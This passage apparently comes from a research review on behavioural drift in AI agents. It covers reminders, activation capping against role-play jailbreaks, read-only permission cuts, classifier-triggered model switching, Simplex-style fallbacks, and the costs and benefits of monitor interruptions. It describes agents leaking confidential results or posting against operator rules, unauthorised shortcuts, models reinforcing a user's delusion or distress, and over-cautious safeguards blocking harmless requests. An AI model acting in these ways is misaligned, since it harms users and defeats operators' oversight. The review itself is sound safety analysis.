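Here $q_t$ is the tested model's distribution over possible next tokens at turn $t$, and $p_t$ is GPT-4.1's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Another model, o1, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the customer's profile and goal.

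| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders reduced divergence by 6 to 12% and raised the ratings by 16 to 27%. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns may have been larger. In some cases, divergence began to rise again after a reminder.

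The paper also claims a reduction of up to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. That figure matches only a separate table, where the model's divergence falls from 0.42 to 0.29. The paper does not explain why these values are so much smaller than the ones above, so the 6 to 12% range is safer to use.

To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

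$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t, \qquad \hat{D}^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

At $\hat{D}^*$ the expected change is zero. A negative $b$ means that high values tend to be followed by lower ones, which the paper interprets as a force pulling the model back. But even without such a force, $b$ would be about −1 if divergence varied at random around a fixed average, with no connection between turns. Without reminders, the estimates of $b$ were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B.

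The estimated levels do not consistently support the claim about reminders either. With reminders, the level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The first of these is doubtful too. Rearranging the equation gives

$$D_{t+1} - \hat{D}^* = (1+b)(D_t - \hat{D}^*)$$

and the fitted $b$ for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders was −2.44. Each departure from 17.6 would then lead to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the fitted process would never settle there.

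The simpler findings are better supported. Divergence did not keep growing in these short conversations, and restating the goal made the customers more convincing to the judge. Since there was little decline, the reminders may have improved instruction-following in general rather than corrected drift.

The simulated students, by contrast, were still losing their symptoms at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that a service agent's questions keep reminding a customer of the goal, while the friend in their conversations never restated the persona. If so, an agent working alone for hours needs reminders more than one that talks to a customer, but nobody has tested this directly.

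### Reminders in coding agents

A reminder that stays in the context may work for longer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the histories of real coding sessions at various points and asked models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they preferred. A model that might say it had no preferences in a fresh chat might answer "Python" after a long session.

The researchers compared how models answered after a real session and after meaningless filler of the same length. They scored how closely the answers matched the usual assistant style on a scale from 0 to 3, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The researchers then inserted one short exchange that restated the assistant's identity and demonstrated the desired style. This restored the usual style in nearly all the models they tried it on,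 and they detected no fading over the period tested.

The contrast with the simulated students may be due to the demonstration, or to the exchange staying in the context instead of disappearing after one reply. However, placebo exchanges suggested a generic effect, so the identity reminder itself may not have caused it. The drift was also mostly harmless. Admitting to liking Python does not make an agent more likely to publish confidential results, although some models that had drifted were worse at following an instruction to output only a single command.

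Ding and colleagues also found a reason to prefer a reminder to a reset. When the models continued the same coding task, the real history made their tool calls more accurate, which the researchers attribute to the useful information in it.

The best source of evidence on whether reminders help agents complete tasks is *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This team at Meta added a second model that monitors an agent's work and keeps notes on requirements, facts about the environment and failed attempts. The second model updates the notes at fixed intervals and decides whether to send a reminder. The team instructed it to send one only if something in the notes is likely to affect the agent's next decision.

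When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. Some of this gain may have come from a stronger model's help. The gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points when Opus 4.6 was also the agent.

The Meta team reports that sending reminders selectively worked better than sending one at every check. This fits the idea that content matters more than schedule, since the checks came at fixed intervals and the second model chose what to say. It also suggests that needless reminders hurt working agents' performance, even if they did little harm to the simulated students. The success rates are net figures, so they don't show how many failures the reminders prevented and how many they caused. That breakdown matters more for warnings that an agent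 is making a mistake, because those warnings may be wrong.

### Changing activations instead of text

Someone who runs the model can also intervene without adding anything to the context. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. It uses the Assistant Axis, the same direction with which they tracked how far a model had moved from its usual character. Software measures the model's position along this direction as it processes each token. If the position is too far from the assistant end, the software moves it back to a fixed minimum:

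$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum. If $\tau$ is 10, the software adds $3v$ to the activations when the position is 7 and changes nothing when the position is 12. The activations in all other directions stay the same.

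Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of normal and role-playing answers. This was close to the average position of a normal answer, so the cap probably adjusts many normal answers slightly. The cap had to act on several layers to be useful, and the best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The main test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt telling the model to play a character who would answer it. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. A 60% cut from those rates would still let 26 to 35% of the attacks succeed.

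The researchers chose the settings that performed best on these same attacks and benchmarks, so performance on new ones may be somewhat worse. The attacks also put the model in character from the start, so they test resistance to manipulation rather than gradual drift.

The evidence on gradual drift consists of a few conversations replayed with the same user messages. In one, Qwen increasingly endorsed a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. It responded more cautiously with capping. In another, the uncapped Llama encouraged a user's suicidal distress, while the capped model recognised signs of it. These failures are important to prevent, but a few selected examples are not enough to estimate how often capping would prevent them.

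Sometimes the conversation itself corrects the drift. After one attack put Qwen in the role of a criminal information broker, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Capping may disturb the model less than a constant push towards the assistant end, because it leaves the model alone when its position is acceptable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect less disturbance overall. However, this advantage depends on a well-chosen minimum, and one set in English does not suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured Qwen's normal position in 31 languages and found that the average was above the English minimum only in English.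 In the other 30, the cap would alter the model's normal behaviour, much as a faulty monitor raises a false alarm on a typical reply. The change would be largest in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues did not test whether these changes make answers worse.

Capping would probably do little to keep the coding agent to its Slack-only rule. Models stayed within their normal range on the Assistant Axis during coding conversations, and an agent can post to the wrong place while still sounding like a helpful assistant.

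## Does a simpler task, fewer permissions or a different model help?

All three responses can help, but there is little evidence that any of them corrects drift. Splitting a task raises success rates when an agent has failed at the whole task. Removing permissions stops some harms immediately, provided something outside the model enforces the restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic switch models automatically in some conversations, but the trigger is usually the topic rather than a departure from earlier behaviour.

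### Splitting a task after it fails

The most direct test of this approach used a model that is now very old. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, gave GPT-3.5 household chores in a text game, purchases to make on a simulated shopping site, and items to craft from Minecraft recipes. Their method works as follows:

1. An executor (one use of the model) attempts the whole task and reports "task completed" or "task failed".
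2. If it fails, a planner (another use of the model) splits the task, usually into three to five sub-tasks. The planner also states whether all of them must succeed or any one will do.
3. The executor attempts each sub-task. The planner splits any that fail, down to a fixed depth.

For example, an agent told to put a clean mug on a desk may fail because it can't find a mug. The planner then makes finding a mug a separate task. If the agent fails at that too, the planner splits the task into looking on the countertop or in the cabinet.

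| Method | Chores (134 games) | Shopping (100 requests) | Crafting (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long attempt at the whole task | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Every task split in advance | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| Whole task retried | 47.8% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Whole task retried with written feedback | 57.5% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Task split only after a failure | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

The method made about as many model calls as the two retry methods, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Splitting every task in advance didn't help with chores and nearly halved success at shopping, which is a reason to split a task only after it fails. However, the advance plans were also more detailed, so timing was not the only difference. Current models can do far more in a single attempt and might gain less on tasks like these.

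Nobody seems to have tested task splitting as a response to behavioural drift. The method splits a task when the executor itself reports failure, but an agent that had just posted its results on GitHub against instructions would probably report success. Prasad and colleagues found that the reports closely matched the true outcomes in their environments, but they acknowledge that models may judge themselves less well elsewhere. To use the method against drift, an operator would need a separate monitor to decide when an attempt had failed. The failed attempt may also have done damage that wouldn't arise in a text game, such as by sending an email.

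Once the sub-tasks succeed, the agent returns to normal and attempts the next request whole. Splitting a request takes more time and model calls, and a sub-task may omit a rule from the original request. If the planner writes "submit the results" and leaves out "only to Slack", the sub-task is more dangerous than the original task. Each sub-task therefore needs a complete instruction, including any rule that applies to it.

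Some newer systems are designed to limit these drawbacks. *SAGE* (2026) rewrites only the unfinished steps of a failed sub-goal and keeps the completed steps and the plans for later sub-goals. *OneDayAgent* (2026) splits long requests from the start, partly to prevent goal drift, and keeps the original request as the overall aim. Its later sub-tasks receive the accumulated results but not the full record of earlier steps. The method is therefore partly a reset, so an improvement could come from the shorter context rather than the smaller task.

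### Cutting an agent to read-only

Cutting permissions limits what an agent can do with its tools. An alarm can trigger the cut, or the operator can require approval in advance for certain actions, such as deleting a database. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to refuse tool calls outside the approved scope, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human review, and block actions when no reviewer is available. The guidance gives no figures on how well these measures work.

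Claude Code's auto mode blocks one action at a time, so it has to detect each new attempt. Removing a permission blocks every later action of the same kind, including attempts that auto mode would have missed.

Suppose the coding agent from earlier is renaming a function that appears in 12 files, while a training run it started continues on a rented server. After changing seven files, it turns to the public contest and tries to submit its results on GitHub. The monitor raises an alarm, and software restricts the agent to read-only access. It can still open files, search, and fetch web pages, but it can't edit anything, run commands or post.

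Some harms stop at once:

- The agent can't change or delete more files, including any notes that it would read in later sessions.
- It can't publish, upload or send anything through its posting tools.
- It can't start new programs. (If it kept its command line, "read-only" would mean little, because most commands can write files.)

Others continue:

- Anything the agent has already published stays public.
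- The training run keeps spending money, and it can still write wherever its own permissions allow.
- The agent can read confidential files that it doesn't need.
- It can leak data by including it in the address of a web page that it requests. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI lists leaked credentials among the risks of internet access and recommends limiting agents to trusted domains and safe types of request. An ordinary page request counts as a safe type, so the limit on domains matters more here.
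- It can give bad advice, and a user with full permissions may follow it.
- It can influence other agents that still have write access, if they read its output.
- Whatever caused the drift is still in the context.

The cut also leaves seven files using the function's new name and five using the old one, so the program probably won't run. Someone has to finish the change or undo it.

Restoring access is harder than removing it. Good behaviour in read-only mode is weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with write access, because it has had no chance to misuse that access. Refused attempts to write are more informative. If the agent keeps trying to submit to GitHub, the operator should not restore access. Otherwise, a sensible rule is for a person to find and remove the cause of the drift, then restore only the permissions that the remaining work needs, which here are access to the project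 files and Slack.

Operators can also forget to restore access. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* warns that settings changed during an incident and never reverted can make an agent behave differently in production than in testing. AWS recommends keeping tool permissions in a versioned store and regularly comparing them with the settings in use. Operators could also set a deadline for reviewing each emergency restriction.

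If the alarm was false, the user loses the time until someone restores access. This is usually a smaller loss than ending the session, since the agent keeps its findings and can go on reading.

### Handing the conversation to another model

Unlike a reset, switching models normally keeps the context, so the new model reads the same misleading history. Switching may still help, because Zhu and Yuan found that some models follow a standing rule much better than others. But each model in their tests had handled its own conversation from the start. There seems to be no published test of whether a model that takes over a drifted session behaves better than the one it replaces.

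OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer thinking before they answer. OpenAI's reason for the switch was that, in its own tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

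By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decided whether to switch models for each message and that any switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", and the news site The Decoder pointed out that this is broader than acute distress.

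Many users disliked being routed to a different model. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying customers objected to losing the model they had picked, had no way to turn routing off, and often couldn't tell when it had happened. The Decoder also described complaints from neurodivergent users and people under stress, who got overly cautious replies to neutral statements. These complaints show that switching had drawbacks, but not how often it was a mistake, and OpenAI's announcements gave no false-alarm rate.

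OpenAI soon changed this design. In October, it said it would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. The figure is for an update to the default model, so it is not evidence that routing works.

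In December OpenAI withdrew the whole router, including the distress routing, from free users and those on the cheapest subscription. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays WIRED's reporting, OpenAI justified this by saying that its new default model scored better on safety benchmarks. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. If the default model had become good enough, there was little reason to keep switching models, but the benchmark claim is OpenAI's own.

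Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, falls back to a less capable model when classifiers flag certain requests. The aim is to stop users from getting dangerous help that only the stronger model can give. The classifiers look for requests about offensive cybersecurity, much of advanced biology and some work on building AI models, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the software runs the blocked request again on an Opus model in the same conversation, tells the user, and labels the answer. Opus then stays selected until the user switches back, whereas OpenAI's router assessed each message separately. Switching back may fail if the flagged request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file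 or a search result can also cause a switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. An unattended agent might stop there.

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% includes correct switches, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average, so it reveals little about the users most affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, expecting many false alarms. In Anthropic's testing, an August update cut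 biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms by Anthropic's later standard.

In June, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

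A false alarm gives the user a weaker answer and sometimes a larger bill. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, and charges separately for the reply from Opus, but it does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point. It says this is because false alarms are rarest in the categories it bills for, but it does not publish false-alarm rates for those categories.

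OpenAI has used a similar fallback for its coding models. *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers reroute high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks, and that OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Affected accounts could regain access by joining a programme that verifies users' identities.

Switching to a weaker model is reasonable when the danger is what a malicious user could do with the stronger one. It is much less clearly the right response when an agent has stopped following its operator's rules, because a less capable model may not follow them any better.

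### The Simplex architecture and the missing safe fallback

Control engineers have used fallbacks with much stronger guarantees since the 1990s. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody has proved safe runs a machine most of the time, and a simple controller that has been proved safe can take over. A small decision module, also proved correct, chooses between them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which adapts the design to neural networks, has the module switch when the complex controller proposes an "unrecoverable action", one that would lead within one time step to a state from which the simple controller can no longer guarantee safety.

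Let $x_t$ be the machine's state, $a_t$ the complex controller's proposed action, $b(x_t)$ the simple controller's action, and $f(x_t, a_t)$ the state that would follow from $a_t$. Let $R$ be the set of safe states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The action taken is

$$u_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } f(x_t, a_t) \in R \\ b(x_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

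If the machine starts in $R$, it stays there, because the module allows $a_t$ only if the next state is in $R$, and the simple controller never leaves $R$.

For example, if a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. The module checks every tenth of a second, and the car covers 2 metres between checks. With 41 metres left, waiting for the next check at full speed would leave only 39, so the module brakes immediately. It takes control before anything has gone wrong, whereas an alarm about drift usually comes afterwards. The module can give control back when the road is clear.

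No language model has a comparable fallback for its general work. GPT-5 Instant and Opus 4.8 are language models too, and nobody has proved that they will behave safely in every conversation. There is no formal definition of a safe reply to a person in distress, and it is often impossible to know what a command will do until it runs.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace a proof that the fallback is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. In principle, a second language model could serve as a fallback if software could check each of its actions. Such checks are feasible for aircraft positions, but not for most of what a language model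 writes.

Recent papers that adapt Simplex for language models mostly acknowledge this limitation. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, separates the model's proposal from an independent check but says that it does not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) requires changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure to pass a check, which it describes as probabilistic. *GURU* (2026) gets closer to Simplex by using conventional software, such as a validated solver, as the trusted part, but this works only for tasks that such software can already do.

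For an agent, the nearest equivalent is probably a restriction that the operating system enforces. Engineers can check that a program without write permission cannot change a file, whatever the model outputs. But stopping is not always safe, as the half-renamed function shows. An operator can fix this by having the agent work on a separate copy of the project, so they can always restore the last working version. Restoring a copy can't undo a public post, so the check has to come before the agent posts.

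## When does interrupting an agent do more harm than good?

Interrupting an agent tends to do more harm than good when the agent would probably have succeeded on its own, because an interruption can spoil a good run as well as rescue a failing one. In the main experiment on this question, interruptions never raised the success rate on two benchmarks and raised it slightly on a third, where the agents nearly always failed. Interrupting may still be worthwhile if some runs would end in serious harm, since preventing one leak can justify spoiling many tasks.

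### Rescued runs against spoiled runs

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), who work at Writer, a company that sells AI agents, ran the same tasks with an agent alone and with a monitor that could interrupt it. They combine three rates. The failure rate $p$ is the share of runs that fail without interruptions, the recovery rate $r$ is the share of failures that interruptions rescue, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that interruptions spoil.

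Out of $N$ tasks, $pN$ fail when the agent works alone, and interruptions rescue $prN$ of them. The other $(1-p)N$ succeed, and interruptions spoil $(1-p)dN$ of those. The change in the success rate is therefore

$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d$$

This is positive when $pr > (1-p)d$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. An intervention that rescues 60% of failures and spoils 10% of successes breaks even at a failure rate of 14%, while one that rescues no failures doesn't break even at any failure rate.

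Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate these rates before deployment. They ran one with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, using Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model. The agent failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} = 0.82, \qquad 0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 = 0.045$$

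The failure rate was above the break-even point of 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

The pilot's measured gain of 4.7 points doesn't confirm the formula. The formula is an accounting identity, and $r$ and $d$ came from the same runs as the gain, so the calculated and measured gains differ only by rounding. A real test is whether the pilot's rates hold on a larger set of tasks, where they correctly predicted a gain but greatly overestimated it. Qwen failed 94.2% of the time on all 202 tasks, and at that failure rate the pilot's $r$ and $d$ imply a gain of 8.1 points. The same kind of intervention gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the monitor's settings.

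One reason is that so few runs succeeded. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 16 successful runs, of which interruptions spoiled 9. Those counts would give a 95% confidence interval for $d$ of about 33% to 77%.

### The experiment

The monitor, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, is a model with 0.6 billion weights. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks it had an AUROC of 0.94. (This is the same measure as the AUC reported for Nautilus Compass, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) When the critic's estimated probability of failure passed 0.6, the software did one of two things:

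- With a step rollback, it also restored the environment before the agent tried again.
- With an appended warning, it let the action stand and told the agent to reconsider because the action might lead to failure.

Each run allowed 15 actions and three interruptions. Besides ALFWorld, the benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions that combine facts from several articles) and GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant with web access). The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw and recalibrated probabilities, making four variants.

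| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% (−2.3) | 49.7% (−7.3) |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% (0.0) | 66.7% (−3.6) |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% (−25.5) | 34.7% (−29.3) |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% (−4.4) | 8.9% (−10.0) |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% (−3.3) | 23.3% (−11.1) |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% (−30.0) | 12.2% (−34.5) |
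| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% (+2.8) | 6.9% (+1.1) |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% (+1.1) | 13.4% (−1.3) |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% (+0.5) | 15.3% (−0.8) |

The 2.8-point gain (p = 0.014) is weaker evidence than it appears, because it came from the best of four variants. Multiplying the p-value by four to correct for this gives 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as a sign of direction rather than a precise estimate.

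The losses for MiniMax are far too large to be chance. On HotPotQA, the share of questions it never answered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because it kept retrying until it ran out of steps. The paper attributes GLM's milder losses partly to recalibration, which made the critic interrupt GLM much less often. But GLM lost nothing on HotPotQA with rollback and the raw probabilities, even though interruptions were frequent, so the agents probably also differ in how well they cope with interruption.

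Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model didn't reliably help. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The specific instructions that worked so well on simulated students may therefore not work on agents in general.

Changing the threshold didn't turn the losses into gains either. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the researchers tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and success ranged from 43% to 54% with no clear pattern. The usual threshold of 0.6 scored 51% here but averaged 54.7% in the main experiment, so a difference of a few points between two thresholds means little.

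On the same questions, they compared the critic with simpler rules:

| When the software interrupts | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| When the critic's estimate passes 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate passes 0.6 | 51.0% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |

The critic's interruptions did only two points better than random ones at the same rate. Most of the harm seems to have come from interrupting at all, rather than from choosing the wrong moments.

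### Why early interruptions did the damage

Vasudev and colleagues report that in every run spoiled by interruption, the agent would have finished correctly within its first two steps if left alone. In one case, Qwen immediately gave the correct start year for a variety show, 1974, but after three interruptions it searched at length and answered 2004. They recommend never interrupting during the first two steps, a rule that recovered 2 to 3 points.

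That advice suits question answering, where an agent may know the answer at once, but it may not suit longer work. On the household chores, a rule that allowed only late interruptions eliminated Qwen's gains. Its success rate was 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% when it worked alone. An agent that codes for hours rarely finishes in two steps, so its spoiled runs would have to have a different cause.

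A more general reason to wait is that agents often correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that operated computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. On websites, GPT-5 recovered from 66 of 201 (33%). A monitor that interrupted at every error would therefore often interrupt unnecessarily. But recovering from an error doesn't always undo the harm. For example, if an agent mistakenly posts results in public and deletes the post an hour later, other people may already have copied them.

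### Was the critic really accurate?

The paper's main claim is that accurate failure prediction does not guarantee effective prevention. The claim is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the critic's AUROC makes it seem, because the critic raised far too many false alarms. AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases and does not show how often it is wrong at the threshold in use.

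In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, the software interrupted Qwen at least three times on 78 of them. Qwen alone had answered 58 of the 100 correctly. So even if all 42 failures were among the 78, at least 36 of the 58 good runs set off an alarm, which is a false-alarm rate of 62% or more. (The net result for this set matches rollback with the raw probabilities. Recalibration reduced the number of interruptions by about a quarter.)

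A critic may also achieve a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are difficult, without detecting that a particular run has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that aggregate scores don't distinguish between these abilities. Such a critic can rank runs well, but it can't identify which step to undo.

Another problem is that the researchers did not compare the recovery and disruption rates with a plain rerun. Agents often get different results on the same task, so some failed runs will succeed the second time and some successful ones will fail, even if nobody interrupts the agent.

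Another of their results gives an estimate of the size of this effect. Taking the better of two Qwen runs on HotPotQA would have raised success from 57% to 68%. The second run therefore succeeded on 11 of every 43 failures (26%). If the two runs were equally good on average, it also failed on 11 of every 57 successes (19%). In the set of 100 questions above, interruptions turned 7 of 42 failures into successes (17%) and 11 of 58 successes into failures (19%). Qwen's disruption rate there was no higher than a plain rerun would produce.

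For MiniMax, by contrast, the same kind of calculation suggests that rollback turned about 30 of its 64 successes (47%) into failures, while a plain rerun did so for 11 (17%).

An intervention that did nothing to Qwen would still appear to have $r = 0.26$ and $d = 0.19$. An operator who measured those rates in a pilot and applied them to harder tasks, with a failure rate of 70%, would expect a gain of 12 points from it. The net changes in the results table don't have this problem, because rescues and losses due to chance cancel out on average.

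The paper's pooled counts for each agent also don't fit its main results. GLM has 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a large gain, yet its success rate never rose on either benchmark. The break-even points for individual agents based on these counts are therefore unreliable.

### How much could a perfect monitor gain?

A perfect monitor would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so $d$ would be zero and the gain would be $pr$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain for rollback on HotPotQA and compared it with the gain from choosing the better of two finished runs, also with perfect judgement.

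| Agent | Perfect interruptions | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | +4.7 points | +6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | +4.0 points | +11.0 points |

The ceiling is low because the agents rarely made good use of the interruption. The gains imply recovery rates of only 11 to 18%. A better critic can't raise these rates, but a more useful intervention might.

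Choosing between two runs costs twice as much as a single run, and a person or system has to identify the better one. The critic picked the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to think that an operator could get close to the ceiling.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, separate the monitor's contribution from the agent's in the case of a full restart. Suppose half of all runs would fail, the alarm goes off in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest, and a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $s$. Then $r = 0.9s$ and $d = 0.1(1-s)$, so

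$$\Delta = 0.5 \times 0.9s - 0.5 \times 0.1(1-s) = 0.5s - 0.05$$

The monitor is 90% accurate whatever the value of $s$, the chance that a fresh attempt works. But the effect of interrupting the agent ranges from a loss of 5 points when $s$ is 0 to a gain of 35 points when $s$ is 80%.

Whether an interruption helps or harms can depend on the agent. In one set of experiments on seven software bugs, restarting any attempt that had not succeeded after 16 of its 30 model calls raised success by an estimated 2.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. It lowered success by an estimated 42.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often solved a bug after call 16. Luna's gain came from a single failed attempt and disappeared when 12 more bugs were added (−0.2 points). These estimates are for a fixed cutoff rather than an alarm, but an alarm that tends to go off in slow runs could do similar damage.

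Waiting for better evidence also leaves less time to intervene. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether an agent's stated confidence could predict failure in long search tasks. Of the runs that triggered an alarm halfway through, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs, and the alarms missed 38% of the failures. Predictions improved at the end of the runs, when it was too late to interrupt them.

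### When a disruptive pause is still worth it

The formula measures task success rather than harm, and it treats every failure as equally bad. An agent that finishes its task by posting confidential results on GitHub can count as a success, and an interruption that stops it can count as a disruption. This is a realistic concern because the models that completed the most tasks in tests by Cao and colleagues often took unauthorised shortcuts.

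The remedy is to give harm its own cost, a step that Vasudev and colleagues do not take. Let $h$ be the share of runs that would commit a harmful act, $a$ the share of those acts that the intervention prevents, $H$ the cost of one harmful act and $L$ the cost of one lost task. The average benefit per run is

$$haH - L\,[(1-p)d - pr]$$

If the intervention lowers the success rate, it is still worthwhile when

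$$\frac{H}{L} > \frac{(1-p)d - pr}{ha}$$

Suppose a team runs its coding agent 1,000 times. Without interruptions, 700 runs succeed, and 5 of the 1,000 would publish confidential results. Pausing the agent before risky actions causes 20% of the successful runs to fail (140 tasks) and 10% of the failed runs to succeed (30 tasks), so the team completes 110 fewer tasks. The pause is a bad idea if only task success counts.

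But the pause also stops 4 of the 5 leaks. If each lost task takes half an hour to redo, the team spends 55 hours on rework, or about 14 hours per leak prevented. Most companies would readily accept that, and would probably accept even the roughly 33 hours per leak that MiniMax's 26-point loss implies.

The conclusion depends heavily on how common the harm is. If only 5 runs in 10,000 would leak anything, the time required rises to about 140 hours per leak, and the team would have to think harder about whether to interrupt.

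The type of intervention matters too. The appended warning gave the best task success, but it cannot prevent harm from the flagged action because it lets that action go ahead. A pause limited to a few dangerous actions, such as posting outside the company, would disrupt far fewer runs and might stop nearly as many leaks. An interruption can also cause harm by leaving a job half finished, so $a$ should be lower to allow for this.

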